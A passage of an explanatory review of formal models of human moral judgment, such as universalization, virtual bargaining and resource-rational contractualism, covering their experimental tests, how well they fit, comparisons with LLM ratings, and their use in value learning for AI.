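About 600 people judged this case or a similar one about mushrooms, birds, rabbits or clams. When nobody else was interested, 76 per cent accepted John's act. When all 19 others were interested but held back out of concern for the fish, 44 per cent accepted it, although it was equally harmless.

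The 19 who held back may have given the impression that the community had a norm against the hook, so Levine and colleagues ran a version in which everyone was interested in it but stayed loyal to traditional fishing, without knowing that the hook could do damage. John's act was accepted by 51 per cent of participants when more than five users would destroy the fish, and by 93 per cent when any number of people could use the hook safely. The neighbours behave the same way in both cases, so a norm inferred from their behaviour can't explain the difference.

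Another experiment tested whose welfare people consider. Some philosophers in Kant's tradition object to acts that would defeat their own purpose if everyone did them. John's fishing is such an act, since he would catch nothing in an empty lake. In the new version, he runs a tour boat and wants to use a motor oil that would kill the fish if everybody used it. Losing the fish wouldn't hurt his business. Acceptance still fell from 71 per cent when interest in the oil was low to 42 per cent when it was high, so people were evidently thinking of everyone who used the lake.

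These averages combine people who reason differently. Levine and colleagues asked 350 people about six levels of interest, with a lower threshold for some people and a higher one for others. Fifty-five per cent accepted John's act every time and 18 per cent rejected it every time. The other 27 per cent changed their answers, and their acceptance dropped most steeply around the threshold they had read about. Levine and colleagues fitted the formula to this group alone, using the same $\tau$ and $\beta$ for both thresholds. The formula's score on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, was 621 with an idealised step for $U$ and 609 when $U$ came from other people's ratings of how each outcome would go.

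So the formula describes about a quarter of the sample well. Predicting a whole population would take several models and an estimate of how many people follow each. Some of those who always said no may have been judging outcomes, since about 15 per cent of the raters thought that even one hook would make things worse. Levine and colleagues excluded between a third and a half of the participants in these experiments for failing control questions, such as whether they accepted that nobody else would use the hook, so the percentages describe people willing to accept a rather artificial premise.

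The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that universalization typically required philosophical training. Levine and colleagues tested children aged 4 to 11 with a story about Jimmy, who wants to take a rock from a path for his collection. The children were more likely to allow it when no other child wanted a rock than when others did. The effect was small. Of the 180 children who judged both versions, 143 gave the same answer twice, 26 changed their answer in the predicted direction, and 11 changed in the opposite direction.

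Someone must also decide which principle to universalize. If John uses the hook on 17 July, the principle might be that everyone may use it, that everyone may use it on 17 July, or that everyone called John may use it. Only the first threatens the fish. People pick the sensible principle without noticing, but the model has no procedure for choosing it.

### When may someone jump the queue?

Unlike the lake, where no rule covers the new hook, a queue has a rule that everyone knows. Awad and colleagues studied when people make exceptions to it. They kept the answers of 301 participants, each of whom judged every story set in one of three places. Participants also rated how much better or worse off cutting in would leave the first, middle and last person in line, the whole line, and the person who cut in. They also said how things would go if everyone in the same situation cut in.

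Awad and colleagues coded by hand whether the person in each story wants the main service that the line provides, which is the closest thing in these data to the rule's purpose. The main service is buying something at the deli, the security check at the airport, and the toilet in the bathroom line. A customer who wants a glass of tap water is not after the main service, but one who wants another soda is, even if serving the two takes equally long. This may be why skipping the line seems fine for the water but not for the soda. But a rule that exempted only people who don't want the main service would send a diabetic who urgently needs sugar to the back of the deli line. It would also make every verdict all-or-nothing, whereas acceptance varied by degrees from story to story. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the coding is debatable, because one could also describe the deli's main service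 as anything the cashier provides.

The rating about everyone cutting in correlated most strongly with the verdict. People were also less accepting of cutting in when they thought it would be worse for others. These correlations are weaker evidence for universalization than the lake experiments, because someone who already disapproves of an act may imagine worse consequences as a result. Whether people gave the ratings before or after their verdicts had no detectable effect on the verdicts.

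The benefit to the person cutting in had no detectable effect, which is surprising given the case of the diabetic. But the ratings of that benefit didn't depend reliably on the reason for cutting, so participants may have understood the question differently from how Awad and colleagues meant it.

Awad and colleagues model these judgments by extending the CP-net, a diagram of conditional preferences such as "red wine rather than white if there is meat". Their version has three layers: the scenario (the place and the reason for cutting in line), the person's evaluations (the costs to others, what would happen if everyone did it), and the verdict. Arrows show which elements depend on which others. An arrow from the scenario straight to the verdict represents fast, rule-like judgment, and a path through the evaluations represents slower thinking about costs or agreement.

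The tests supported including both kinds of path in the diagram. The airport, for instance, has a direct arrow because verdicts there differed from those in the other two places. That comparison used only four stories from each place, so the difference may come from the choice of stories. More importantly, Awad and colleagues tested only which arrows belong in the diagram. They don't report how accurately the diagram predicts verdicts, so it's better thought of as a list of what a predictive model should include.

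### Bargaining with someone who isn't there

Virtual bargaining means judging an act by imagining what the affected people would agree to if they could negotiate. For example, a co-worker who takes some coffee from your desk may be sure that you would have said yes. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people use virtual bargaining to decide when to break a rule. To keep participants from relying on familiar cases, the study used an unusual story in which a wealthy stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the front door blue.

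Under the simple rule that only owners may alter their property, Hank should refuse to paint his neighbour's door blue. But if the stranger offers a million dollars, Hank could pay the neighbour far more than most people would want in return for having a blue door. The agreement model therefore predicts that the act becomes more acceptable as the offer rises, and less acceptable as the neighbour's likely demand rises. If the stranger offers only $100 for demolishing the house, Hank couldn't use it to pay the neighbour enough to agree.

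In the first experiment, 360 people judged ten kinds of damage, from a repainted mailbox to a demolished house. Each person saw one offer, between $100 and $1 million, or a version in which the stranger threatened to kill Hank's son. Another 100 people named the smallest sum they would accept for each kind of damage to their own property. Hank doesn't know how attached his neighbour is to the mailbox, so Levine and colleagues assumed that people cautiously imagine a demand near the top of the range of these answers, and used the amount that would satisfy 90 per cent of the people asked.

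Acceptance rose with the offer and fell with the demand, as the model predicts. However, 59.7 per cent of participants rejected every case they saw, as if the rule had no exceptions. Both effects remained among the other participants, but the effect of the offer was weaker. The model was tested with an ordinary regression on the two amounts, which doesn't simulate a negotiation. *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has since worked towards a probabilistic model.

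The same pattern would appear if people approved whenever the total gain exceeded the total loss, or if they expected Hank to weigh his neighbour's welfare against his own. To separate these explanations from the agreement model, Levine and colleagues asked how much Hank should pay the neighbour if he had accepted the offer. Two people bargaining might settle on covering the damage or on sharing the money equally. Many participants chose an even split, whatever the damage. Among the rest, the payments tracked the neighbour's likely demand when the offer was $10,000 or more, but not when it was smaller. This was expected, because smaller offers rarely covered the demand.

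But people who cared about both total welfare and the neighbour could produce those two answers without imagining any bargain. The second experiment addressed this possibility. Here the stranger offers Hank a million dollars to pick a name from the phone book and paint that person's house. He picks Steve, whom he has never met and can't contact before he has to decide. Hank has also read about Carol, another stranger, whose house somebody painted by mistake. The 163 people in the analysis chose the most acceptable thing for him to do:

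| What Hank should do | Participants |
|---|---|
| Accept and give Steve some of the money | 42.3% |
| Refuse | 41.7% |
| Accept and give some to both Steve and Carol | about 10% |
| Accept and keep it all | 3.7% |
| Accept and give it to charity | 1.8% |
| Accept and give some to Carol only | 0% |

A person who only wanted the money to do the most good would presumably send it to charity. A person who only cared about owners with unwanted paint would treat Steve and Carol alike. Steve's special claim makes sense if Hank needs his agreement, but also if people follow a simpler rule that you pay for what you damage, which involves no imagined negotiation. That rule doesn't explain why so many people in the first experiment thought the neighbour should get half.

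It is also unclear whether people imagine bargaining with the actual person or with a reasonable one. Suppose Hank knows that his neighbour is unreasonable and would refuse even a deal that benefited him. If the actual neighbour's agreement matters, Hank should turn the stranger away, but if a reasonable person's agreement matters, he can accept the offer. In a study of 145 people, participants favoured accepting and sharing the money more often when the neighbour was reasonable, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.055). Philosophers also disagree about how to describe the bargainers. In David Gauthier's theory they know their own interests and pursue them, while John Rawls has them choose principles without knowing who they will be.

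### Choosing how hard to think

Participants in all these experiments seem to use several methods. *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of how the methods fit together. Contractualism is the family of moral theories that base right and wrong on what people would agree to. According to resource-rational contractualism (RRC), the ideal way to settle a conflict of interests is for everyone affected to negotiate. That usually takes too much time and effort, so people approximate the result. They can save effort on the process, by simulating a negotiation or reusing an old result, and on the terms, by settling many cases at once:

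| What the agreement covers | People negotiate | Someone simulates it | Someone reuses an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | Neighbours talk it over | Virtual bargaining | Precedent |
| How much each person's welfare counts | A health body decides how to share out scarce treatment | Working out how much an act shows one person values another | Standard weights, such as counting everyone equally |
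| A rule for all such cases | A legislature passes a law | Universalization | A familiar rule |

The models in the previous section also fit here. Mikhail's ban on purposeful battery would be a familiar rule, and the weights people give to kin and strangers would belong in the middle row. This is a claim about how moral thinking is organised. Le Pargneux (2025) points out in *Contractualist Moral Cognition* that a person can reach a contractualist result by following a rule or adding up consequences, without thinking about agreement.

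To define the ideal agreement, the theory borrows from the mathematician John Nash, who proposed in 1950 that rational bargainers will choose the arrangement $x$ with the largest product of gains:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x)$$

$\Delta u_i(x)$ is how much person $i$ gains compared with having no deal. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with ten tokens, each worth $1 to one player and $2 to another. Giving all ten to the second player produces the largest total, $20, but the product is zero because the first player gains nothing. Giving each player five tokens produces gains of $5 and $10, with a product of 50. Moving a token either way lowers the product to 48, so the even split has the largest product, although its total is only $15.

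In their paper on AI alignment, Levine and colleagues add a formula for deciding how much effort to spend. Each method $m$ leads to some arrangement $x_m$ at a cost $C$, which covers thinking, remembering and asking people questions. The best method is the one that achieves

$$\max_{m \in M} E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m,x_m)\right]$$

where $E$ is the average over everything the decision-maker is unsure about.

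Suppose a stranger offers Hank $1,000 to paint his neighbour's door, and the nuisance to the neighbour amounts to $200. Hank can follow the rule and refuse, which costs no thought and leaves both men where they were. Or he can simulate the bargain. He thinks there is an even chance that the neighbour would agree, and imagining the conversation carefully would settle the matter. If the answer is no, he refuses after all. If it is yes, he pays the neighbour $600, and each of them gains $400. With gains in hundreds of dollars and an invented cost of 10 for the thinking, the sums come out like this:

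| | Offer of $1,000 | Offer of $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each man's gain from a deal | 4 | 9 |
| Product of the gains | 16 | 81 |
| Expected product, with an even chance of a deal | 8 | 40.5 |
| Simulating, after the cost of thinking | −2 | 30.5 |
| Following the rule | 0 | 0 |

Hank should follow the rule for $1,000 and think it through for $2,000.

The example also shows why it is hard to decide when to simulate. Hank needs a fair idea of the nuisance and of the neighbour's attitude before he can tell whether simulating is worthwhile, and forming that idea already takes much of the effort of simulating. People would need some easily judged clue to go by, such as the size of the stakes.

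The other difficulty is that whether Hank should simulate a bargain depends on the units used to measure gains. Nash's solution picks the same split in any units, but measuring the neighbour's gains in tens of dollars instead of hundreds makes every product ten times larger. The expected product for the smaller offer becomes 80, so Hank should now simulate that bargain too. Preventing this would require a common scale for everyone's gains and for the effort of thinking, which the formula doesn't include. Levine and colleagues describe the formula as one of several possible ways to formalise the problem.

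### Raising the stakes

If people weigh effort against benefit, they should rely on rules when little is at stake and think harder when more is. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, tested this on 200 people, 50 in each of four conditions. (They gave the same questions to LLMs, which come up in the section on training.)

In one scenario, a doctor at an urgent care clinic faces a line of ten patients. The rule is first come, first served, but the first patient is never the sickest. Symptoms range from low to medium severity in the low-stakes version and from medium to high in the high-stakes version, and the gap between the first patient and the sickest is the same in both. In the other scenario, the stranger offers Hank either $50,000 or $5 million to paint ten neighbours' front doors. Participants rated both options from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable).

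| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the first patient in line | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Treat someone else first | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Turn the stranger away | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Paint the doors | 4.4 | 5.3 |

All four averages moved in the predicted direction. The changes were larger in the clinic scenario, where the preferred option reversed. In the property scenario, turning the stranger away remained the more acceptable option even at $5 million.

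These results fit RRC, but they don't establish that anyone changed methods. A person who simulated the bargain every time would also judge the act more favourably at $5 million, because the neighbours would be more likely to agree. Someone who always weighed outcomes might also think it worse to keep a patient with severe symptoms waiting than one with moderate symptoms. Wu and colleagues mention another theory, threshold deontology, under which a rule holds unless breaking it would prevent something bad enough. This theory also predicts more rule-breaking at high stakes, but effort plays no part in it.

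A more direct test is to make thinking harder and see whether people rely more on rules. Wu and colleagues summarise experiments that did this with time pressure and other kinds of mental load. Some found a decrease in judgments based on consequences, some found no effect, and one found an increase.

High stakes can also favour rules. Air-traffic controllers and pilots follow fixed procedures because lives depend on everyone doing what the others expect. A pilot who improvised alone would be dangerous, even with a better plan. RRC could count the risk of confusion against improvising, but it would then no longer predict that higher stakes generally make judgment more flexible. In life-and-death dilemmas, people often stick to a rule against killing, possibly because refusing to kill makes them look trustworthy. The formula doesn't include reputation, although a version of the theory could.

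### Contracts, parties and rivals

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on RRC in June 2026, some of which object to its proposed mechanism. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which method people use, partly because simple habits of judgment persist and influence them.

The theory also doesn't specify how the mind represents a contract. It could be a list of cases, a general rule, or something like a small probabilistic program, such as "you may do this if you are nearly certain that the other person would want it". A list is easy to start but grows with every new case, while a general rule takes more work to find but is then easy to store. Until someone specifies the format, nobody can calculate $C$ or predict when a person will stop listing exceptions and adopt a new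 rule. Probabilistic programs are an attractive candidate because real agreements often contain deliberately vague terms, such as a ban on "unreasonable" searches, which a strict list of conditions can't express.

Other objections concern who takes part in the bargaining. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that Levine and colleagues understate how many ordinary moral judgments their theory can't easily explain, including those about animals and people not yet born. A hen can't offer anything or walk away from a deal. If the product of gains leaves her out, her suffering counts only as far as some human bargainer minds it. If the product includes her, she is treated as a bargainer even though she has no power to bargain. Her protection then comes from the decision to include her, which the theory would need to explain separately.

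Bargaining power is also a problem for these models when people can negotiate. Suppose two people are dividing $10, and one of them will get $4 anyway if the talks fail. Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, gives that person $7 and the other $3. Many people would call $5 each fair. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman, in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, note that earlier research found egalitarian intuitions to be widespread. They suggest that what people judge fair depends on whether they see the situation as a bargain. But Levine and colleagues cite experiments in which people who worked together divided resources much as Nash's solution predicts and considered the result fair.

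Levine and colleagues had already written that RRC doesn't explain every part of moral thinking, and had noted that many people believe those with little or no bargaining power still have basic rights. In their 2026 reply, they accept that the commentaries clarified RRC's limitations, and they revise the theory in response.

The most general challenge is that the theory's successes may not depend on contracts. Lieder, Cheung and Maier argue in *What is Morality for?* that other moral theories can be combined with limited mental resources in the same way. A consequentialist could say that the ideal is to do the most good, and that rules, precedents and imagined bargains approximate it with less thought. Such a theory would also predict more careful thought at higher stakes. It has more trouble explaining why almost nobody in the phone-book experiment wanted Hank to give the money to charity.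 But a consequentialist could reply that people are following a rule of paying those whose property they alter, and that this rule does good in the long run.

The ten-token example shows how hard it is to distinguish the two theories. If the players negotiate over that one division, they split the tokens evenly. But suppose they must agree in advance on a rule for many such divisions, with a coin toss deciding each time who values the tokens more. An even split would earn each player $7.50 per division on average, while giving all the tokens to whoever values them more would earn each player $10. Both should therefore agree to the second rule, which is also the one a consequentialist would choose.

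## How well tested are these models against real people?

Predictions from the 2015 model of intention correlate at 0.97 with people's average answers to trolley problems. The two-stage model of kidney allocation was tested on individual choices, which are harder to predict than averages, and it predicted 90 per cent of them.

### What a fit measures

To get a correlation like 0.97, researchers average the answers to each case and measure how closely the averages and the model's predictions follow a straight line. If half the participants call an act fine and the other half call it terrible, a model that predicts a rating in the middle will match the average without matching anyone's answer. Accuracy on single choices is a stricter test, because the model has to predict what a particular person picked.

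A model's accuracy can also be misleadingly high when most answers are the same. In the experiment about Hank and his neighbour's property, about 60 per cent of participants rejected every case they saw. A model that always answered "unacceptable" would therefore be right at least six times in ten.

Neither measure means much if researchers compute it on the same cases they used to fit the model. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through any two points. The intention model had five adjustable numbers for 11 set-ups. Researchers usually guard against this problem by holding some cases back. Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to 70 per cent of each participant's choices, scored it on the other 30 per cent, and repeated this 20 times. Such a test detects a model that has merely fitted chance patterns in the data, but it is worse at detecting a wrong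 theory, because the held-out pairs of patients are much like the rest.

Even a perfect model would make mistakes, because people disagree with each other and are sometimes inconsistent themselves. The best score any model could reach is called the noise ceiling. If 73 of 100 people accept an act, a model that makes one prediction for everybody can be right about at most 73 of them.

Correlations have a ceiling too, because an average taken from a few people is partly luck. Suppose the true acceptance rates for a set of cases have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and 25 people answer yes or no to each case. The luck of who happened to answer adds an error of about 10 points to each average. The highest correlation a model could expect is then

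$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{20^2}{20^2+10^2}} \approx 0.89$$

With 400 people per case, the error falls to 2.5 points and the ceiling rises to 0.99. A correlation of 0.89 would be as good as possible in the first study but could be improved in the second.

### Nearly perfect correlation, wrong ratings

The best-known correlation in this area comes from Dillion and colleagues (2023), who compared ratings of 464 moral scenarios by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, with ratings by people and found a correlation of 0.95. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) write in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that this result encouraged the idea that LLMs could replace human participants in some studies.

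Schröder and colleagues put 30 of the scenarios, standardised in format, to new participants and to several newer LLMs. These are the average ratings for the first nine on their list, on a scale from −4 (immoral) to 4 (moral):

| Act | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Pays off debts before buying things for themselves | 2.56 | 3.70 |
| Stops his wife from leaving home or seeing others | −3.00 | −3.98 |
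| Breaks a wounded combatant's hand to get information | −2.30 | −3.94 |
| Houses a sick sister's five children for a year | 3.40 | 3.89 |
| Closes the lift before an elderly neighbour can get in | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Copies a classmate's answers in an exam | −2.24 | −3.80 |
| Cuts off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Turns down a well-paid job at an arms company on principle | 2.40 | 3.86 |
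| Drives an hour out of their way to give a friend a lift | 3.14 | 3.78 |

The two columns correlate at 0.99, but the LLM's rating is more extreme than people's in every row, by an average of 1.1 points. The correlation doesn't reflect this because it only measures how well a straight line fits the ratings, and a line can fit just as well when the LLM's ratings are all about 40 per cent too extreme.

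The figure is also high because the list mixes clearly good acts with clearly bad ones. The correlation drops to 0.48 among the five bad acts and to 0.37 among the four good ones, though these figures are rough because there are so few cases. People rated confining one's wife 0.76 points worse than cheating in an exam, but the LLM rated the two only 0.18 points apart. An AI trained on ratings like the LLM's would learn to avoid both acts, but little about which to avoid if it couldn't avoid both.

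Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, used stricter measures. They took 62 moral dilemmas from four psychology papers, collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each, and sorted the dilemmas by whether people mostly said yes, mostly said no, or were split. GPT-4, the best of the LLMs they tested, put 42 per cent of the dilemmas in the right category. People were split on 29 of the 62, so labelling every dilemma "split" would have scored 47 per cent. GPT-4 did better where people largely agreed. Given one dilemma that most people accepted and one that most rejected, it would have ranked the accepted one higher about 74 per cent of the time.

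These LLMs are long out of date, so we can't infer much about current ones from their scores, but the method is still useful. Psychologists had written the stories to vary particular factors, such as whether a death was a means or a side effect, so Nie and colleagues could measure how much each factor changed the answers. The LLMs weighed the factors quite differently from people, which an overall score would not have shown. Researchers could test cognitive models the same way, although they would first have to turn all 62 stories into features.

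### The record so far

The table sets out the main evidence for the models that make predictions about particular cases.

| Model | Domain | People and cases | Held-out cases? | Headline result | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention and lives, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | Trolleys | 100 people, 11 set-ups | No | Correlation of 0.97 with average answers | No repeat reported |
| Individual weights within a group, Kim and colleagues | Driverless cars | Samples of 4 to 128 people, 13 choices each | Yes, 5 of each person's 13 | More accurate than simpler models with shared weights or no group | Agrawal and colleagues reused Moral Machine data |
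| Universalization, Levine and colleagues | Overfishing | 350 people, six levels of interest | No | Describes the 27% whose answers varied | Same team, with other stories |
| Preference diagram, Awad and colleagues | Queues | 301 people, 25 stories | No | No accuracy reported | No repeat reported |
| Virtual bargaining, Levine and colleagues | Damage to property | 360 people, ten kinds of damage | No | Both effects in the predicted direction | Same team, with a second story |
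| Choice of method by stakes, Wu and colleagues | Clinic queue, property | 200 people, two scenarios | No | All four averages moved as predicted | No repeat reported |
| Two-stage editing, Cousins and colleagues | Kidney allocation | 15 and 40 people | Yes, 30% of each person's choices | 90% of choices | Two studies, with different features |

Only two of the seven models were tested on held-out cases, and both describe choices between two options with a fixed list of features. The table lists no test in which a separate research group collected new answers and checked the same equation with the same parameter values. That would be the most informative test, because the second group could not adjust the model to fit its data.

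A model with no numerical fit in the table may still be better supported than one with a fit. In the fishing experiments, universalization correctly predicted when acceptance would fall, and rival theories didn't. This is stronger evidence for the theory than a high correlation that several theories could have achieved. But it is less useful to an engineer, because a training process needs a measure of how bad an act is compared with the alternatives, and a prediction that acceptance will fall doesn't provide one.

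### Do people agree with themselves?

The kidney data come from two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, who showed participants some pairs of patients repeatedly. On controversial pairs, people changed their answers roughly 10 to 18 per cent of the time.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people, who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session they compared 60 pairs of patients, described by eight features such as years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the features and the patients' positions shuffled so that participants would not remember them. On average, people departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

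These rates probably understate how much people wavered. Someone who attended three sessions saw each pair six times, and their "usual" answer is the one they gave more often. A person who answered by coin toss would still appear to give their usual answer 66 per cent of the time, on average. The participants were also unusually persistent, since 1,227 people passed the attention checks and only these 404 completed at least three sessions.

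Some of the change followed a pattern. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and a person's models differed more as more time passed between sessions. Some participants came to rely on fewer features. Others changed with no clear pattern, as they might if they were tired or distracted. Predictions for the least stable people had error rates 5 to 16 per cent higher than for the most stable, and the errors grew over time.

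People can also change their minds while explaining themselves. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 20 interviews about kidney allocation, in which four participants revised an opinion during the discussion and six were unsure of their judgments. A list of choices doesn't distinguish lapses of attention, which an engineer would want to average out, from considered changes of mind, which the engineer might want to follow.

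This instability makes the kidney model's 90 per cent accuracy more impressive. If people depart from their usual answer 10 to 18 per cent of the time on controversial pairs, no model could predict more than about 82 to 90 per cent of those answers. The ceiling for the whole data set must be higher, since many pairs are easier, but it can't be 100 per cent. Several different models, from logistic regression to a neural network, also reach 89 or 90 per cent on the first of the two studies, as one would expect if they were all close to the ceiling. If so, even a correct theory of how people choose might improve the score very little.

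### Imagined choices and real ones

The experiments behind these models used imaginary cases, except for the trades of money for electric shocks. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested whether people do what they say they would. They brought students into a room with two cages wired to an electroshock machine. After 20 seconds, five mice in one cage would receive a very painful shock unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse in the other cage instead. The students didn't know that the machine would never deliver a shock.

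Of the 192 students who faced the real choice, 16 per cent did nothing to help the five mice. Among 83 others who only read about the situation, 34 per cent said they would do nothing. All the students had previously rated ten trolley-style dilemmas. Those ratings predicted what the second group said they would do (an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 means no relationship), but they didn't significantly predict what the first group did (1.35). They did predict how much the first group doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

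The psychologists Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant result for imagined choices and a nonsignificant one for real choices don't show that dilemmas predict imagined choices better. They tested the difference directly and found it wasn't significant. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept the point and admit that the study was far too small for that test. Two other critics, Plunkett and Greene, combined the students' ratings of acting and of not acting into one score, which was marginally related to the real choice. Bostyn and Roets consider the combined score flawed and call for larger replications.

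Later experiments found an apparently weak link between people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas and their real choices. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025) reports on 794 people who chose whether two volunteers or a third would receive real, painful shocks. Their answers to traditional dilemmas "moderately" predicted their choices. Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, describes the connection as "only very modest". Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, replaced the people on the tracks with other participants' one-dollar bonuses. The 301 participants had answered ordinary trolley problems four or five years earlier, and those answers were a statistically significant predictor of whose money they destroyed.

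Some of the weakness may come from measurement. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of dilemma research, calls the evidence on predicting behaviour "rather mixed" and notes that many studies observe each person's behaviour only once. If people answer the same question differently each time, a single choice is a poor guide to what they generally do, and even an excellent measure of their principles will predict that choice badly.

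Participants in the shock experiment also weighed considerations that the trolley models leave out. They faced the same choice twice, the second time after watching the volunteers receive the first shock. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. One participant spared the pair the first time and then, in effect, had to decide whether the same person should suffer again. A model that counts only lives and intentions would treat the two rounds as identical. Other participants thought the pair could at least comfort each other, or didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim.

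For value learning, a gap between people's verdicts and their conduct isn't necessarily a failure. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) replied to the mouse study that hypothetical judgments matter even if they don't match behaviour. Many more people judge such decisions than ever have to make them. An engineer who wants an AI to act in ways people approve of needs their verdicts more than a forecast of their behaviour. The mouse experiment still poses a problem for that engineer, because twice as many students declined to intervene in the hypothetical choice as in the real one. Either the imagined choice missed something or the pressure of the moment distorted the real one, and the data don't show which.

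### Which countries, and which options?

The Moral Machine has by far the widest reach of these data sets. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 39.61 million choices from 233 countries and territories. Overall, visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The young were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than the old, or roughly three choices to one. Among the nearly half a million visitors who also completed a survey about themselves, age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to these preferences and reversed none of them.

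Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents each and found three clusters. The "Western" cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the "Eastern" one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the "Southern" one covers Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. In the Southern cluster it was stronger, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally.

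These visitors chose to play an online game, so they don't represent their countries. Awad and colleagues argue that the answers still track real cultural differences, because countries culturally closer to the United States on the World Values Survey also gave answers more similar to American ones (a correlation of 0.49). If so, it matters which people a model pools together. If a Japanese visitor had answered only a few questions, Kim and colleagues' model would pull its estimate for that visitor towards a mostly foreign average. Separate averages for each cluster would reduce this error, but someone would have to decide how to divide people into moral communities.

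A larger sample doesn't help if the question leaves out the answer people want to give. The psychologists Bigman and Gray objected that the Moral Machine's forced choices hide a wish for equal treatment, since the site has no option for giving everyone the same chance. Suppose one visitor believes that cars should protect children first. Another believes that cars should ignore age, but saves the child when age is the only difference between two victims, because the site requires a choice. Their answers are identical, so any model fitted to them will assign both visitors the same weight for youth.

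Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues say that this clashes with the strong preference for sparing the young, and warn of a backlash when a car eventually sacrifices children. They also say that public preferences shouldn't necessarily decide policy. But if many visitors resemble the second visitor, the public may disagree with the German rule less than the clicks suggest. Finding out would take a new survey with a third option. More respondents or a better model of the existing choices wouldn't help, because the original survey didn't offer that option.

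## Does fitting a cognitive model beat learning directly from labels?

The Moral Machine may not have offered the answer some visitors wanted to give, but it collected enough choices for researchers to fit a psychological theory and a neural network to the same data and compare how well they predict new choices. Which one predicts better depends on how many choices the researchers use.

### Wrong assumptions against too little data

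Suppose a researcher wants to predict the share of people who will accept an act with features $x$. Call the true share $f(x)$. The researcher collects yes-or-no labels, fits a model and gets a prediction $\hat g(x)$. Other respondents would have led to a slightly different prediction, and $\bar g(x)$ is the average of all the predictions that samples of this size could produce. If $y$ is a new person's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), the expected squared error is

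$$E\big[(y-\hat g(x))^2\big] = \big(f(x)-\bar g(x)\big)^2 + E\big[(\hat g(x)-\bar g(x))^2\big] + \sigma^2$$

The first term is the error from wrong assumptions, which more labels do little to reduce. The middle term is the error from too little data, which shrinks as labels are added. The last term, $\sigma^2$, is the disagreement among people, which no model can remove.

Take again the ten yes-or-no features that describe 1,024 kinds of case. One model gives each feature a weight, and the other estimates a separate score for every kind of case. Estimating $k$ numbers from $n$ labels adds an error of roughly $k\sigma^2/n$. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 0.2, and the weighted sum would be off by 10 percentage points even with unlimited data, which makes a squared error of 0.01. Leaving out the disagreement, which is the same for both, the errors are:

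| Labels | Ten weights | 1,024 separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.011 | 0.100 |
| 20,480 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 204,800 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

With two labels per kind of case, the crude theory is far more accurate than the model that learns directly from labels. The two are equally accurate at about 20,000 labels, and after that only the model that learns directly from labels can improve. If the theory were off by 5 points instead of 10, it would stay more accurate until about 81,000 labels.

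Neural networks fall between these extremes. They tend to give similar answers to similar cases, so they need fewer labels than a table of separate scores, and a network pretrained on large amounts of text may need far fewer.

### Fifteen million decisions

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, made the comparison on 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their theory gives each group a value:

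$$V = \sum_i N_i u_i - aS - bC$$

Here $N_i$ is how many characters of type $i$ are in the group and $u_i$ is what one of them is worth. $S$ is 1 if the car has to swerve to save the group, $C$ is 1 if the group is crossing illegally, and each is 0 otherwise. $a$ and $b$ are the respective penalties. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two values into a probability. With 20 types of character and two penalties, this "hybrid" model has 22 numbers to fit.

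The neural network received the same information and had over 3,000 numbers to fit. Unlike the hybrid, it was free to value a girl differently depending on which side of the road she was on. Agrawal and colleagues trained every model on about 80 per cent of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest, so the test dilemmas were new to it. These are the results with the full data:

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
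|---|---|
| The two penalties only | 63.0% |
| The characters' values only | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% |
| Hybrid after four rounds of added features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

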